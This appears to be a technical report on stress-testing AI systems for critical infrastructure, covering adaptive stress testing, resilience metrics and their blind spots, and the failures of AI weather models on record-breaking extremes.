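A reverse stress test doesn't need a list of threats or their probabilities, so it can turn up conditions that will practically never occur. It also covers only the outcomes that the company thought to name. The island's equation is simple enough to solve by hand, but with a complex AI model whose errors depend on everything that happened earlier in the evening, testers usually have to search for the dangerous conditions by running the simulator many times.

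### Too many combinations

Suppose the company lists ten stressors, such as an error in the temperature reading, a fall in wind speed and a delay in the dispatcher's commands. It gives each five levels, from none to severe. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. At one minute per run, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

A *pairwise* design includes every pair of levels at least once instead of every full combination. Ten stressors with five levels each form 45 pairs of stressors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, which gives 1,125 pairs of levels to cover. Each run sets all ten stressors at once, so it covers 45 of them. The design therefore needs at least 25 runs, and in practice it takes a few dozen because some pairs inevitably repeat.

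The smaller design can miss failures that need three or more conditions. For example, take three faults that are each either present or absent: a broken line, a frozen sensor and a telephone outage. Four runs cover every pair:

- no faults
- the line and the sensor
- the line and the telephones
- the sensor and the telephones

If the staff can cope with any two of these faults but not with all three, the system passes every run. In the full example, ten stressors at five levels each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and one run covers 120 of them. A design of 40 runs therefore covers at most 4,800, leaving at least 68% untested.

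Pairwise designs also usually leave out the order and timing of the faults and any value between the chosen levels. If the company tested temperature errors of zero, three and six degrees, for example, it would not learn that problems start at 3.4 degrees. One stressor can also hide the effects of another. If the most severe command delay makes the dispatcher shut itself down, every run with that delay reveals very little about the other nine stressors. The company should look for runs like this and repeat them with a shorter delay.

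### Random sampling and adaptive stress testing

Testers can also draw the disturbances at random, with probabilities taken from weather records and equipment histories. Random draws can produce combinations nobody would have thought of, and if the probabilities are realistic, the share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure. The main problem is that good systems rarely fail. If the dispatcher fails on one evening in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random evenings has about a 90% chance of including no failures.

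*Adaptive stress testing* uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbances. Its goal is to find the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. At each step *t*, the simulator is in a state *s*ₜ and receives a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a change in the wind. A probability model gives *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), the probability of that disturbance in that state (or its probability density, if the disturbance can take any value in a range). The search algorithm then tries to:

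maximise Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to the final state being a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the highest sum is the most probable one. Suppose the dispatcher would fail after either one violent jump in demand, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three smaller disturbances, which each have a probability of 1 in 10. If the rest of the evening is the same, the jump contributes −9.2 to the sum (in natural logarithms) and the three smaller disturbances together contribute −6.9, so the algorithm would select the smaller disturbances. This is useful because people who imagine worst cases tend to think of the violent jump.

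Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out a version that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds up a tree of the choices it has tried. It works like this:

1. The algorithm resets the simulator to the same starting state.
2. It follows the tree of disturbances from earlier runs, choosing one at each step and sometimes adding a new one.
3. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and completes the run with random disturbances.
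4. It scores the run. Each step earns the log-probability of its disturbance. A failure at the end earns a large bonus, while a run without a failure incurs a penalty that grows with its distance from failure.
5. It updates the average score of each disturbance it chose from the tree, and saves the whole run if it is the best so far.
6. It repeats the process until it reaches its limit on runs or computing time, then returns the best run for testers to replay.

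In step 2, the algorithm has to balance disturbances that have scored well against those it has hardly tried. It picks the disturbance with the highest value of:

*Q* + *c*√(log *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the disturbance's average score so far, *N* is the number of visits to that point in the tree, *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried that disturbance there, and *c* sets how much the algorithm explores. The penalty in step 4 also helps, because it gives the algorithm something to improve before it has found any failure. For the island, the distance from failure could be the least spare power at any point during the evening.

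The algorithm can also work without access to the system's internals. It chooses the random seeds that produce the disturbances, and the simulator only has to return the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred and how close the run came to one. A company could therefore test a dispatcher whose supplier keeps the code secret.

Lee, Kochenderfer and others developed the method for aircraft and introduced it in 2015. The 2018 paper describes tests on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The method found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same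 computing time.

The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision and then searched for the worst outcomes, so the 18% does not estimate the danger of flying. The individual failures are more informative than this rate. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower towards the other. Some encounters with three aircraft failed because the system coordinated them in pairs, which could leave all three with the same instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

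A path is "most likely" only according to the probability model. Some of the near-collisions involved sudden, aggressive manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues considered even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the early alerts pilots receive about nearby traffic. When a search found nothing, the researchers could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one. The island company could estimate the probabilities of wind and temperature from its records. But intruders do not choose targets at random, so for deliberate attacks it would make more sense to search for the most damaging sequence, or the one that takes the least effort.

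Lee and colleagues also built a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, running 2,700 starting encounters and keeping the ten best paths from each. The search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall but had weaknesses of its own, partly because it tended to issue alerts later. A company that retrains its AI dispatcher could use the same comparison to look for evenings that the old version handled but the new one does not.

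The method later spread to other vehicles and equipment. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which disturbances to choose. This found failures that were more likely to occur than those the tree search found, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. In one failure, a predicted curve ran about three nautical miles past where it should have ended. A neural network can similarly learn to attack an AI that controls a simulated power grid.

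### Leaving out the cause

A *threat-agnostic* test removes a function without specifying the cause. The company might cut off the dispatcher's temperature feed for six hours and leave open whether ice, a hacker or a billing dispute was responsible. This approach is appealing because it can prepare operators for causes they haven't thought of. A test in which a power station lost its cooling water would have been useful preparation for the jellyfish.

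Trump and colleagues argue that predefined scenarios cannot capture new combinations of threats or the way failures spread between systems. They propose identifying the functions that matter most, linking each to features that protect it, such as spare components, and choosing metrics for those features. Their stress test then includes random failures of the network's nodes and links. Cheshomi and colleagues point out that disasters with different causes often have similar consequences, such as breakdowns in transport and supply chains. *High impact low probability events* (2026), a research review, likewise calls for a "hazard-agnostic" approach.

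Leaving out the cause is a drawback because the cause often determines what else fails and for how long. An ice storm that destroys the weather station may also block the road that the repair crew needs, whereas a billing dispute that cuts off the weather data would not. A test that only removes functions also misses the AI faults that are hardest to notice, where a function keeps running but gives wrong results. The island company should therefore also feed the dispatcher plausible false temperatures, again without specifying their source.

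Specific scenarios are also easier for operators to use. Control room staff can do little with "loss of external data for six hours", but if they are told that ice has brought down the mast on the northern ridge, they can work out who would drive there and whether the road would be open. Cheshomi and colleagues favour the threat-agnostic approach for rare events, but accept that specific scenarios are more tangible for participants. A sensible compromise is to remove functions one by one and in combination, find the losses that do the most harm, and write a realistic story around those for the operators. Trump and colleagues' approach also allows this, since their stress tests can include heatwaves, floods and predefined threats.

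*Stress-Testing the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures Exposed to Polycrises* (Jovanović, 2025) reaches the same compromise in a different way. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. The method concentrates on extreme threats and uses indicators to describe both the threat and the infrastructure exposed to it. Indicators can reflect, for example, how intense and complex a threat is and how far its effects could spread, so testers can consider a severe threat without settling on one particular storm or attack. The method covers the stages from risk analysis and preparation to recovery and adaptation. It extends DIN SPEC 91461, a 2023 German framework for stress testing industrial sites exposed to cyber-physical attacks, which use computers to disrupt physical equipment.

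Indicators make very different sites easier to compare, but they can hide how a failure develops. Cheshomi and colleagues say the method covers several sectors and involves stakeholders, but lacks exploratory scenarios and a model of how the system changes over time. The island company could score well on reserve power and backup data without discovering that a frozen temperature feed makes the loss of a generator dangerous.

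### What researchers choose in practice

The review by Cheshomi and colleagues suggests that most researchers choose narrow scenarios. It identified 107 studies and analysed 72, made up of 62 case studies and ten conceptual papers. Nearly all of the 72 kept to a single sector, more than half looked only at physical equipment, and just four used human-made stressors. Another 12 either took a threat-agnostic approach or did not define a particular hazard.

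These studies concern infrastructure in general, but choosing scenarios the same way would leave large gaps in a test of AI. A study limited to physical equipment on the electricity grid would leave out the island's frozen temperature feed and the telephone network that carries the readings.

The review is weaker evidence on which scenarios work best. It treats threat-agnostic tests as a requirement for rare events, citing researchers who advocate them, and was funded by an EU project set up to develop "agnostic" risk management. It can therefore show that such tests are uncommon, but not that they find more failures. Its figure of four for human-made stressors probably understates how often people test infrastructure against attackers, because the reviewers searched for peer-reviewed papers containing the phrase "stress test", and security researchers often call their work "penetration testing"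 or "red teaming".

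## What do resilience metrics measure, and what do they hide?

A stress-test run can produce thousands of readings, which testers reduce to a few numbers to judge the run. Each number leaves out most of what happened, and two reasonable metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

### The resilience curve

Most resilience metrics come from the *resilience curve*, a plot of performance over time through disturbance and recovery. Testers usually normalise performance by dividing its value in the stressed run by its value at the same moment in the baseline run. The result, *Q*(*t*), is 1 when the disturbance makes no difference and 0 when the service has stopped. Normalising prevents an ordinary fall in demand at midnight from looking like a failure.

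Suppose a frozen temperature feed and a failed generator leave an island short of power. Supply falls at once to 60% of the baseline, stays there for two hours, rises steadily over the next four hours to 95%, and is still at 95% when the run ends after ten hours. Testers would usually take five measurements:

- *Depth of the drop*: 1 minus the lowest value of *Q*, which is 0.4.
- *Time to detect*: the time from the start of the disturbance until the system or its staff notice it. The curve doesn't show this, so testers have to log it separately. Here, the operators notice after 90 minutes.
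- *Time to recover*: the time until performance returns to a chosen level. Supply passes 90% after about five hours and 26 minutes, but it never returns to 100%.
- *Final level*: the value of *Q* at the end of the run, which is 0.95.
- *Average performance*: (1/*T*)∫*Q*(*t*)d*t* over a run of length *T*. The three stages contribute 1.2, 3.1 and 3.8 hours of full supply, and 8.1 divided by 10 is 0.81.

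The recovery time is either five and a half hours or infinite, depending on what level counts as recovered, so a recovery time means little unless that level is stated.

The best-known summary of the curve is the *resilience triangle*, from *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (Bruneau et al., 2003). An earthquake cuts performance almost instantly and repairs restore it gradually, so the area between the curve and full performance is roughly a triangle. That area, ∫(1 − *Q*(*t*))d*t*, is the loss of resilience. If recovery follows a straight line, the loss equals half the depth of the drop multiplied by the recovery time. A 40% drop repaired over ten hours and an 80% drop repaired over five therefore count the same, as each loses the equivalent of two hours of full service.

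The measure plotted matters as much as the curve's shape. Earthquake engineers plot the services people depend on. SEAOC, the Structural Engineers Association of California, uses the resilience triangle to compare a community's functions over time after an event. Researchers who test AI often plot the AI's own score, which can recover before the community's power is restored.

### Two systems with the same average

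Imagine two AI systems that each manage the power supply of a town with 10,000 homes and a steady demand of 20 megawatts. Over 24 hours, system A fails completely for six hours and works perfectly for the other eighteen. System B supplies 75% of demand throughout. Their average performance is identical:

A: (18 × 1 + 6 × 0) / 24 = 0.75

B: (24 × 0.75) / 24 = 0.75

*Energy not supplied*, the demand that the grid failed to meet, also fails to distinguish the two systems. It is another area on the same graph, and both systems leave 120 megawatt-hours unsupplied. The lowest level of performance does distinguish them, at 0 for A and 0.75 for B. The final level does too, provided A's outage is over by the end of the day, but it favours A.

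To compare the harm, testers need to know how many people lost power at once and how long each of them was without it. In B, the time each home goes without power depends on how the system shares out the shortage. It could cut off the same 2,500 homes all day, or divide the town into four groups and cut off each in turn for six hours.

| System | Energy not supplied | Most homes without power at once | Longest outage for any home |
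|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 MWh | 10,000 | 6 hours |
| B, same homes all day | 120 MWh | 2,500 | 24 hours |
| B, four groups in turn | 120 MWh | 2,500 | 6 hours |

A patient whose breathing machine has an eight-hour battery would be safe under A. Under B, the patient would be safe if the cuts rotate among homes, but not if the same homes lose power all day. However, A would stop every traffic light and water pump in the town at the same time.

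Some services get worse for everybody instead of stopping for some. If the town's water pressure followed these two curves and upper floors needed 70% of normal pressure, they would have no water for six hours with A but would always have water with B. If they needed 80%, they would have no water for six hours with A and all day with B. In such cases, the most useful extra metric is the longest time that service stays below the level users need, which has to come from the users.

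### The model, the system and the service

Testers can measure performance at three levels: the AI model, the AI-enabled system around it, and the service that the public receives.

For the model itself, the usual measure is error, such as the gap between forecast and actual demand. Testers can also measure *calibration*, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, gives a standard way to calculate it. Testers group the answers by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, and a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

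An AI adviser can be well calibrated overall and still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it gives 100 recommendations, each with 90% confidence, and 90 are right, so its calibration is perfect. Suppose also that it was right in 88 of 90 cases in ordinary weather but in only two of ten during storms. An operator who relied on its stated confidence in a storm would usually make the wrong decision. Testers would find this problem by calculating calibration separately for each kind of condition.

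A third measure is the number of *changed decisions*, the steps at which a disturbance makes the AI choose a different action. Tjhay and colleagues count these for AI that relieves overloaded power lines, and score how similar each new action is to the original based on the switches and substations that both affect. A count alone can mislead because one bad change can start a blackout, even though a hundred changes between equally good options do no harm. Once an action has changed, the grid is also in a different state than it would be without the disturbance, so later changes may be sensible responses to that state. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the AI both the true and the altered data in the same state and comparing its choices.

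For the AI-enabled system itself, testers measure how long it survives, how it recovers, and how much work it passes to its fallback. Lassiter and Bent include a human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in. A manageable average rate can hide bursts of interventions. A system that hands control to an operator 24 times a day averages one handover an hour, but if 20 of those handovers come in the ten minutes after a storm hits, one person cannot deal with them all. Testers need separate measures for how well people perform when they take over.

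Energy not supplied and the number of people affected measure the service the public receives. Survival time doesn't, so a controller could get a perfect score by disconnecting a quarter of the homes to keep a simulated grid running for the whole test. Service metrics can also hide an AI's repeated mistakes, because energy not supplied may be zero only because the evening was mild and there was plenty of spare capacity.

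### Reward curves for grid controllers

Many experimental grid controllers use reinforcement learning, with a numerical *reward* that the AI learns to increase. Tjhay and colleagues use that reward as the performance on the resilience curve. They run the controller with and without disturbances, plot the two rewards, and calculate the area between the curves:

area = ∫(*S*(*t*) − *B*(*t*))d*t*

*S* is the reward in the stressed run and *B* is the reward in the baseline run. With this formula, a loss of reward gives a negative area, but the paper's results table appears to use the opposite sign.

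The area can be small even when the controller performs poorly. If the stressed run loses 100 points relative to the baseline and later gains 100, the net area is zero. This could happen in practice because the stressed controller in these tests sometimes earned more than the baseline for a while. Summing losses and gains separately would keep them from cancelling out.

Two further metrics describe the timing. Let *t*₀ be the start of the disturbance, *t*ₘᵢₙ the moment of lowest reward after it, and *t*ₘₐₓ the moment of highest reward after that. Then:

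degradation time = *t*ₘᵢₙ − *t*₀

restoration time = *t*ₘₐₓ − *t*ₘᵢₙ

In one example, the reward started to fall at about step 2,800, reached its lowest point near step 2,990 and peaked near step 3,100. At five minutes per step, the degradation time was about 190 steps, or roughly 16 hours, and the restoration time was about 110 steps, or roughly nine hours.

A long degradation time could mean that the controller resisted the disturbance well or that it kept getting worse for hours. The restoration time has a more serious flaw. Every run has a highest point after its lowest one, so the formula gives a restoration time even if the system never recovers, such as when the reward falls from 100 to 20 and then rises only to 30. Tjhay and colleagues therefore also report the lowest and highest rewards, which can reveal a failed recovery.

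Resilience metrics can also track how closely the grid's state matches its state in the baseline run. In one run, the grid returned to its baseline state about 20 steps after a large departure, but needed about 200 steps after a smaller one. The size of a departure is evidently a poor predictor of how long recovery will take. A state that differs from the baseline is also not always worse, since a grid may have several safe arrangements of its switches.

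### Runs that end early

A simulated run normally stops when the grid collapses. If testers then average a metric over only the steps the system survived, the average omits the period after the collapse, and a system that fails early can look better than one that keeps running.

Suppose controller C earns a reward of 0.95 per step for 200 steps and then blacks out the grid, while controller D earns 0.90 per step for all 1,000 steps. C has the higher average if only the steps before the blackout count, but its average falls to 0.19 if the remaining 800 steps count as zero.

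Timing metrics have the same problem. A run that ends in collapse at step 300 cannot include a 400-step decline or any later degradation. In the tests by Tjhay and colleagues, the most damaging attacker cut survival to less than 30% of normal. Yet its runs had the shortest average degradation time, at 424 steps against 431 to 480 for the other disturbances, and the fewest degradations per 1,000 steps, at 0.38 against 0.62 to 0.88. Early endings probably explain at least part of this, so it would be a mistake to read either figure as a sign of resilience.

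Counting the missing steps as zero corrects the worst of the distortion but exaggerates how long blackouts last. Each of these runs could last 8,064 steps, or 28 days. A blackout on the second day would then count as almost four weeks without power, although engineers might restore the supply overnight. The best solution is to simulate the restoration. An easier one is to report the share of runs that survived next to every average, so that readers can see which averages leave out the failures.

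### Recovery in robots and software agents

Researchers have recently proposed metrics for AI that carries out long tasks step by step, where two systems can both succeed but one may have struggled far more. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) concerns *embodied agents*, meaning AI that acts through a physical or simulated body. It defines three properties:

- *Rebound* is the extra effort needed to get back on course after a disturbance. The researchers compare each step of the recovery with undisturbed runs at the same stage of the task, and count only the excess planning, movement, delay and risk. They divide the total by the amount of work that remained when the disturbance hit, which gives the *recovery cost*.
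- *Stability* measures how much the agent's behaviour fluctuates in response to a small change, such as a reworded instruction. The metric, β, is the largest change in fluctuation per unit of disturbance, so lower is better.
- *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to get worse gradually as stress increases instead of collapsing. Its main metric, *stress capacity*, is the highest stress level, from 0 to 1, at which the agent still meets a minimum standard.

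The researchers tested ten methods of controlling an agent on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding and carrying objects. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, had almost the same success rate (56.3% and 55.8%), but Reflexion's recovery cost was 57.3 and CoPAL's was 11.9. The success rates alone would not show this nearly fivefold difference, which would matter for a robot with a limited battery.

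No method was best at everything. AgentEvolver had a fairly low recovery cost of 19.2 but the lowest stress capacity, at 0.21. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. An agent may have a low recovery cost because it gives up on difficult recoveries, which would be another form of the early-ending problem.

Improving one property also tended to worsen another. A change designed to lower agents' recovery cost cut it from 59.1 to 33.7, but task completion fell from 0.887 to 0.819. Another, designed for high stress, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but increased the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

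These results are useful for showing what success rates leave out, but the tests were all in simulated homes. Whether the results carry over to physical robots is left to future work, and household tasks are very different from inspecting a substation.

The stress capacity can also overstate how much stress an agent can handle. To decide whether an agent meets the minimum standard, the researchers compare several measures with their thresholds and average the worst few. If safety is at 0.8 of its required level and progress is at 1.3, the average is 1.05 and the agent passes. They also define a strict check for individual runs that uses only the worst measure. The capacity is the highest stress level at which the agent passes, so an agent that failed at a stress level of 0.4 but passed again at 0.8 would get a capacity of 0.8.

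For software agents, which carry out tasks by using programs and websites, Lassiter and Bent describe a self-recovery rate proposed by AlShikh and colleagues in 2025:

self-recovery rate = tasks in which the agent recovered from its own errors / all multi-step tasks

An agent that never makes an error would score zero, because the metric divides recoveries by all tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first makes errors in ten and recovers in eight, while the second makes errors in 60 and recovers in 30. The second scores 30% against 8% for the first, although it leaves 30 tasks unfinished instead of two. Dividing by the number of tasks in which something went wrong would be more informative, and injecting the same errors into both agents' work would be fairer still. The survey gives the formula but no measured rates, so it contains no evidence that the metric predicts good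 performance.

The survey also describes a fault robustness score, which divides an agent's accuracy with faults by its normal accuracy. An agent that is right 40% of the time with or without faults gets a perfect score of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% gets 0.9, even though it is right about twice as often as the first agent during faults. The resilience curve has the same weakness, because normalising compares each system only with its own normal performance. Testers should therefore publish the baseline performance as well.

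### Getting better after a disruption

A system can recover from every failure and still have the weakness that caused them. *Antifragility* is the property of improving because of disruption. Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday (2026), in *Beyond Resilience*, propose a way to measure it in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Let *U*(*s*) be a system's performance under a disturbance of size *s*. Their score is a weighted sum of four parts:

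1. *Jensen gain*: average performance across varying disturbances, minus performance under the average disturbance.
2. *Post-disruption gain*: performance after the system has adapted, minus its earlier performance under the same disturbance.
3. The reduction in how susceptible the system is to the disturbance.
4. The reduction in recovery time.

To illustrate the first two parts, they let the disturbance *s* vary evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The original system's performance is 1 − 0.3*s*². Since *s*² averages 1/12 over this range, average performance is 0.975. Performance under the average disturbance, which is zero, is 1, so the Jensen gain is −0.025. After adapting, the system performs at 1 + 0.2*s*², and the Jensen gain is about 0.017. The post-disruption gain is 0.5*s*², which is positive for any nonzero disturbance.

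The adapted system in this example works better with disturbances than without them, which is hard to imagine for most infrastructure. A grid that supplies every customer on an average day cannot do better on a bad one, so its Jensen gain can never be above zero. Flowerday and colleagues require both gains to be positive before they call a system antifragile, so such a grid could never qualify, however much it improved after each storm. Post-disruption gain is more practical because it only measures whether the changed system does better in a retest.

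The paper describes the numbers in its example as "illustrative rather than empirical", and it does not estimate all four parts from data. It also analyses recordings from an industrial control test rig under attack. Across 14 successive attack periods, the equipment's average deviation from normal tended to shrink. The attacks differed and nobody had adapted the system between them, so the trend may reflect milder later attacks rather than learning. The paper calls the result exploratory and does not claim to have shown antifragility.

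### The case for a single index

A *composite index* combines several metrics into one number. This appeals to a utility that must choose between suppliers or check whether an update has made its AI less resilient. A single number also makes it harder to highlight only the flattering results. Common measures have long been in demand. The National Academies' *National Earthquake Resilience* (2011) noted that no standard metric existed for disaster resilience.

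*Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mobile network in which AI detects attacks, reroutes traffic and undoes harmful changes. The attacks included floods of traffic, false sensor data and tampering with the AI. The network's resilience index settled at about 0.9, above the required 0.85, while a conventional network's stayed around 0.75. The AI-driven network also lost fewer data packets, 4–5% compared with more than 15%, but the paper gives 1% as the recommended limit for mission-critical services. An emergency service that relied on the index would therefore have chosen a network that lost too many packets for its needs.

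It is also unclear what the index measures. In one passage it combines availability, recovery time and the reduction of an attack's impact, but another lists availability, latency and security. Neither gives weights. The paper, a preprint submitted for peer review, also has two formulas for resilience as an area under the curve. One adds up performance over a period and divides by the length of that period. The other adds up performance only until recovery but divides by the time until the system is stable. If a network runs at 90% for six hours, recovers fully, and counts as stable two hours later, it passes under the first formula with 0.925 over the eight hours and fails under the second with 0.675.

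An index can do more damage if a system uses it to make decisions. Lizos and colleagues let theirs adjust the point at which the network starts to defend itself:

threshold = minimum reliability + *α* × (resilience − required resilience) − safety margin

The defence starts when reliability falls below the threshold. The paper says that falling resilience makes the defence start earlier, but with a positive *α*, falling resilience lowers the threshold, so reliability has to fall further to trigger the defence. A separate attack alarm can still start it.

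Even a clearly defined resilience index can rank systems differently depending on its weights. Suppose one system scores 0.9 for keeping the service going and 0.5 for recovery, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the second scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.70. If continuity counts for 70%, the first leads by 0.78 to 0.69. The right weights depend on whether the public would prefer fewer interruptions or shorter ones, which an engineer cannot determine by measuring the systems.

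Averaging can also hide the worst case. Lassiter and Bent distinguish average success across disturbances from worst-case success, which counts a task only if the agent completes it under every disturbance. If an agent attempts ten tasks under five disturbances each, and fails each task under exactly one disturbance, its average success is 80% and its worst-case success is zero. The drawback of worst-case success is that it can never rise as testers add disturbances, and a single unrealistic one can reduce it to zero.

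The choice of scenarios has a similar effect on an average. A system that scores 0.95 in storms and 0.40 with a frozen sensor averages about 0.90 if the test contains nine storms and one frozen sensor, but about 0.68 if it contains five of each. The choice of time window can also change which system scores higher. If system A's six-hour outage comes at the start, its average is 0 after six hours, 0.75 after a day and 0.875 after two days, while system B's stays at 0.75.

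A single index is most useful for comparing versions of one system on a fixed set of scenarios. To decide whether a system is good enough, it makes more sense to set a separate minimum for each outcome that matters and use an index only to rank the systems that meet them all.

| Metric | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | The worst moment | How long it lasted |
| Time to detect | How long a fault went unnoticed | Whether anyone responded well |
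| Time to recover | How soon performance reached a chosen level | Harm before then, and any later relapse |
| Average performance | Total loss over the run | Whether the loss was brief and total or long and partial |
| Longest time below the needed level | Whether users could cope | How far below the level performance fell |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy overall | Overconfidence in rare conditions |
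| Survival time | How long the system avoided collapse | Customers it cut off to survive |
| Recovery cost | Effort behind a successful recovery | Recoveries the agent never attempted |
| Energy not supplied | Total unmet demand | Who lost power, and for how long |
| Composite index | A quick comparison under fixed conditions | Trade-offs, and failures that other scores offset |

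## How do AI systems perform in disasters unlike their training data?

How well an AI system copes with a disaster depends heavily on whether its training data contained anything similar, and often the data did not. If a "100-year" flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, a 30-year record has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of containing at least one. Even when the record contains one, training gives it little weight. A three-day flood takes up about 0.03% of a 30-year record, so a model can predict it badly and still have a low average error.

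A disaster can also push conditions outside the recorded range. Even if a town's electricity demand has always risen by the same amount for each degree the temperature drops, the data don't show what happens five degrees below the record low, where heating equipment may behave differently.

Several inputs may shift together, as they did when Dubai flooded in April 2024. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that wind and humidity there were each near the top of their past ranges but not beyond them. Their combination was unprecedented and carried more moisture north than the region had seen in the training data. An area 100 kilometres square around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, against a previous maximum of 33 mm. An alarm that checked wind and humidity separately for unprecedented values would not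 have gone off.

### Withholding the strongest storms

Testers often hold out past cases at random from the training data. As *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out, this does not directly test whether a model can go beyond its training data, because equally extreme storms can end up in both the training data and the test data.

In a *withheld-extremes test*, testers remove the strongest events from the training data, train a model from scratch, and test it on events of that strength. They cannot use an existing model because it was trained on the events they want to withhold. They also need a control model, trained with the same amount of ordinary data removed instead, to check that any loss of accuracy is not just the result of having less data.

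Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it. FourCastNet is an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as the input for the next. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

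The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. To exclude storms of roughly Category 3 and above, they deleted every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data. They prepared five training sets and trained five copies of the model on each. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

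| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific only | Much better in that ocean than after removing all strong storms |
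| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | Much better in that ocean than after removing all strong storms |

The model, trained without any strong storms, tracked a strengthening storm for about a day, until the actual pressure approached 988 hPa. After that, the predicted storm almost stopped strengthening. If the storm's pressure was already below that level when a forecast began, the model predicted that it would weaken. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Every forecast from this model kept Lee's pressure above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all forecasts from the full and control models took it below 970 hPa. Emergency planners using this model would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and the forecast would have given no sign that it was wrong.

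The model trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of weaker cyclones. A buyer who compared the models on average accuracy would therefore have missed the problem.

The test covered one type of disaster and one model, which the researchers chose partly because it required little enough compute to train 25 times. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but did not test any.

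### Learning from storms elsewhere

A model can sometimes make up for a short local record with data from other parts of the world. When the researchers removed only the Western Pacific's strong storms from the training data, FourCastNet still predicted that storms there would intensify, in many cases to pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 test storms there, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

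Training on other storms helps a model only if those storms work in a similar way to the ones it has to forecast. All five training sets included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model forecast Category 5 cyclones. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released as moisture condenses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

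The AI models that successfully forecast the Dubai storm had probably learned from similar storms elsewhere. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak of more than 50 mm, well above the region's previous maximum of 33 mm. A third model, FuXi, got the time and place about right but predicted less than 33 mm. Sun and colleagues found many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain, and no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones. They did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch because of the cost, so this explanation has weaker support than the FourCastNet result. A physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately.

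A local record of past events is therefore a poor guide to which scenarios will cause an AI model to fail. Testers should look for events unlike any in the training data, including data from other parts of the world.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations that apply to unprecedented conditions as well as to those already recorded. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land into a grid and counted a record whenever a grid cell passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that month. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records,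 although a single heatwave could produce many records.

The AI weather models were mostly more accurate than HRES, a physics-based model, across all days. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors almost regardless of how far ahead the forecast was made. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. They also tended to fail on the same events, so a second AI model may be a poor backup for the first.

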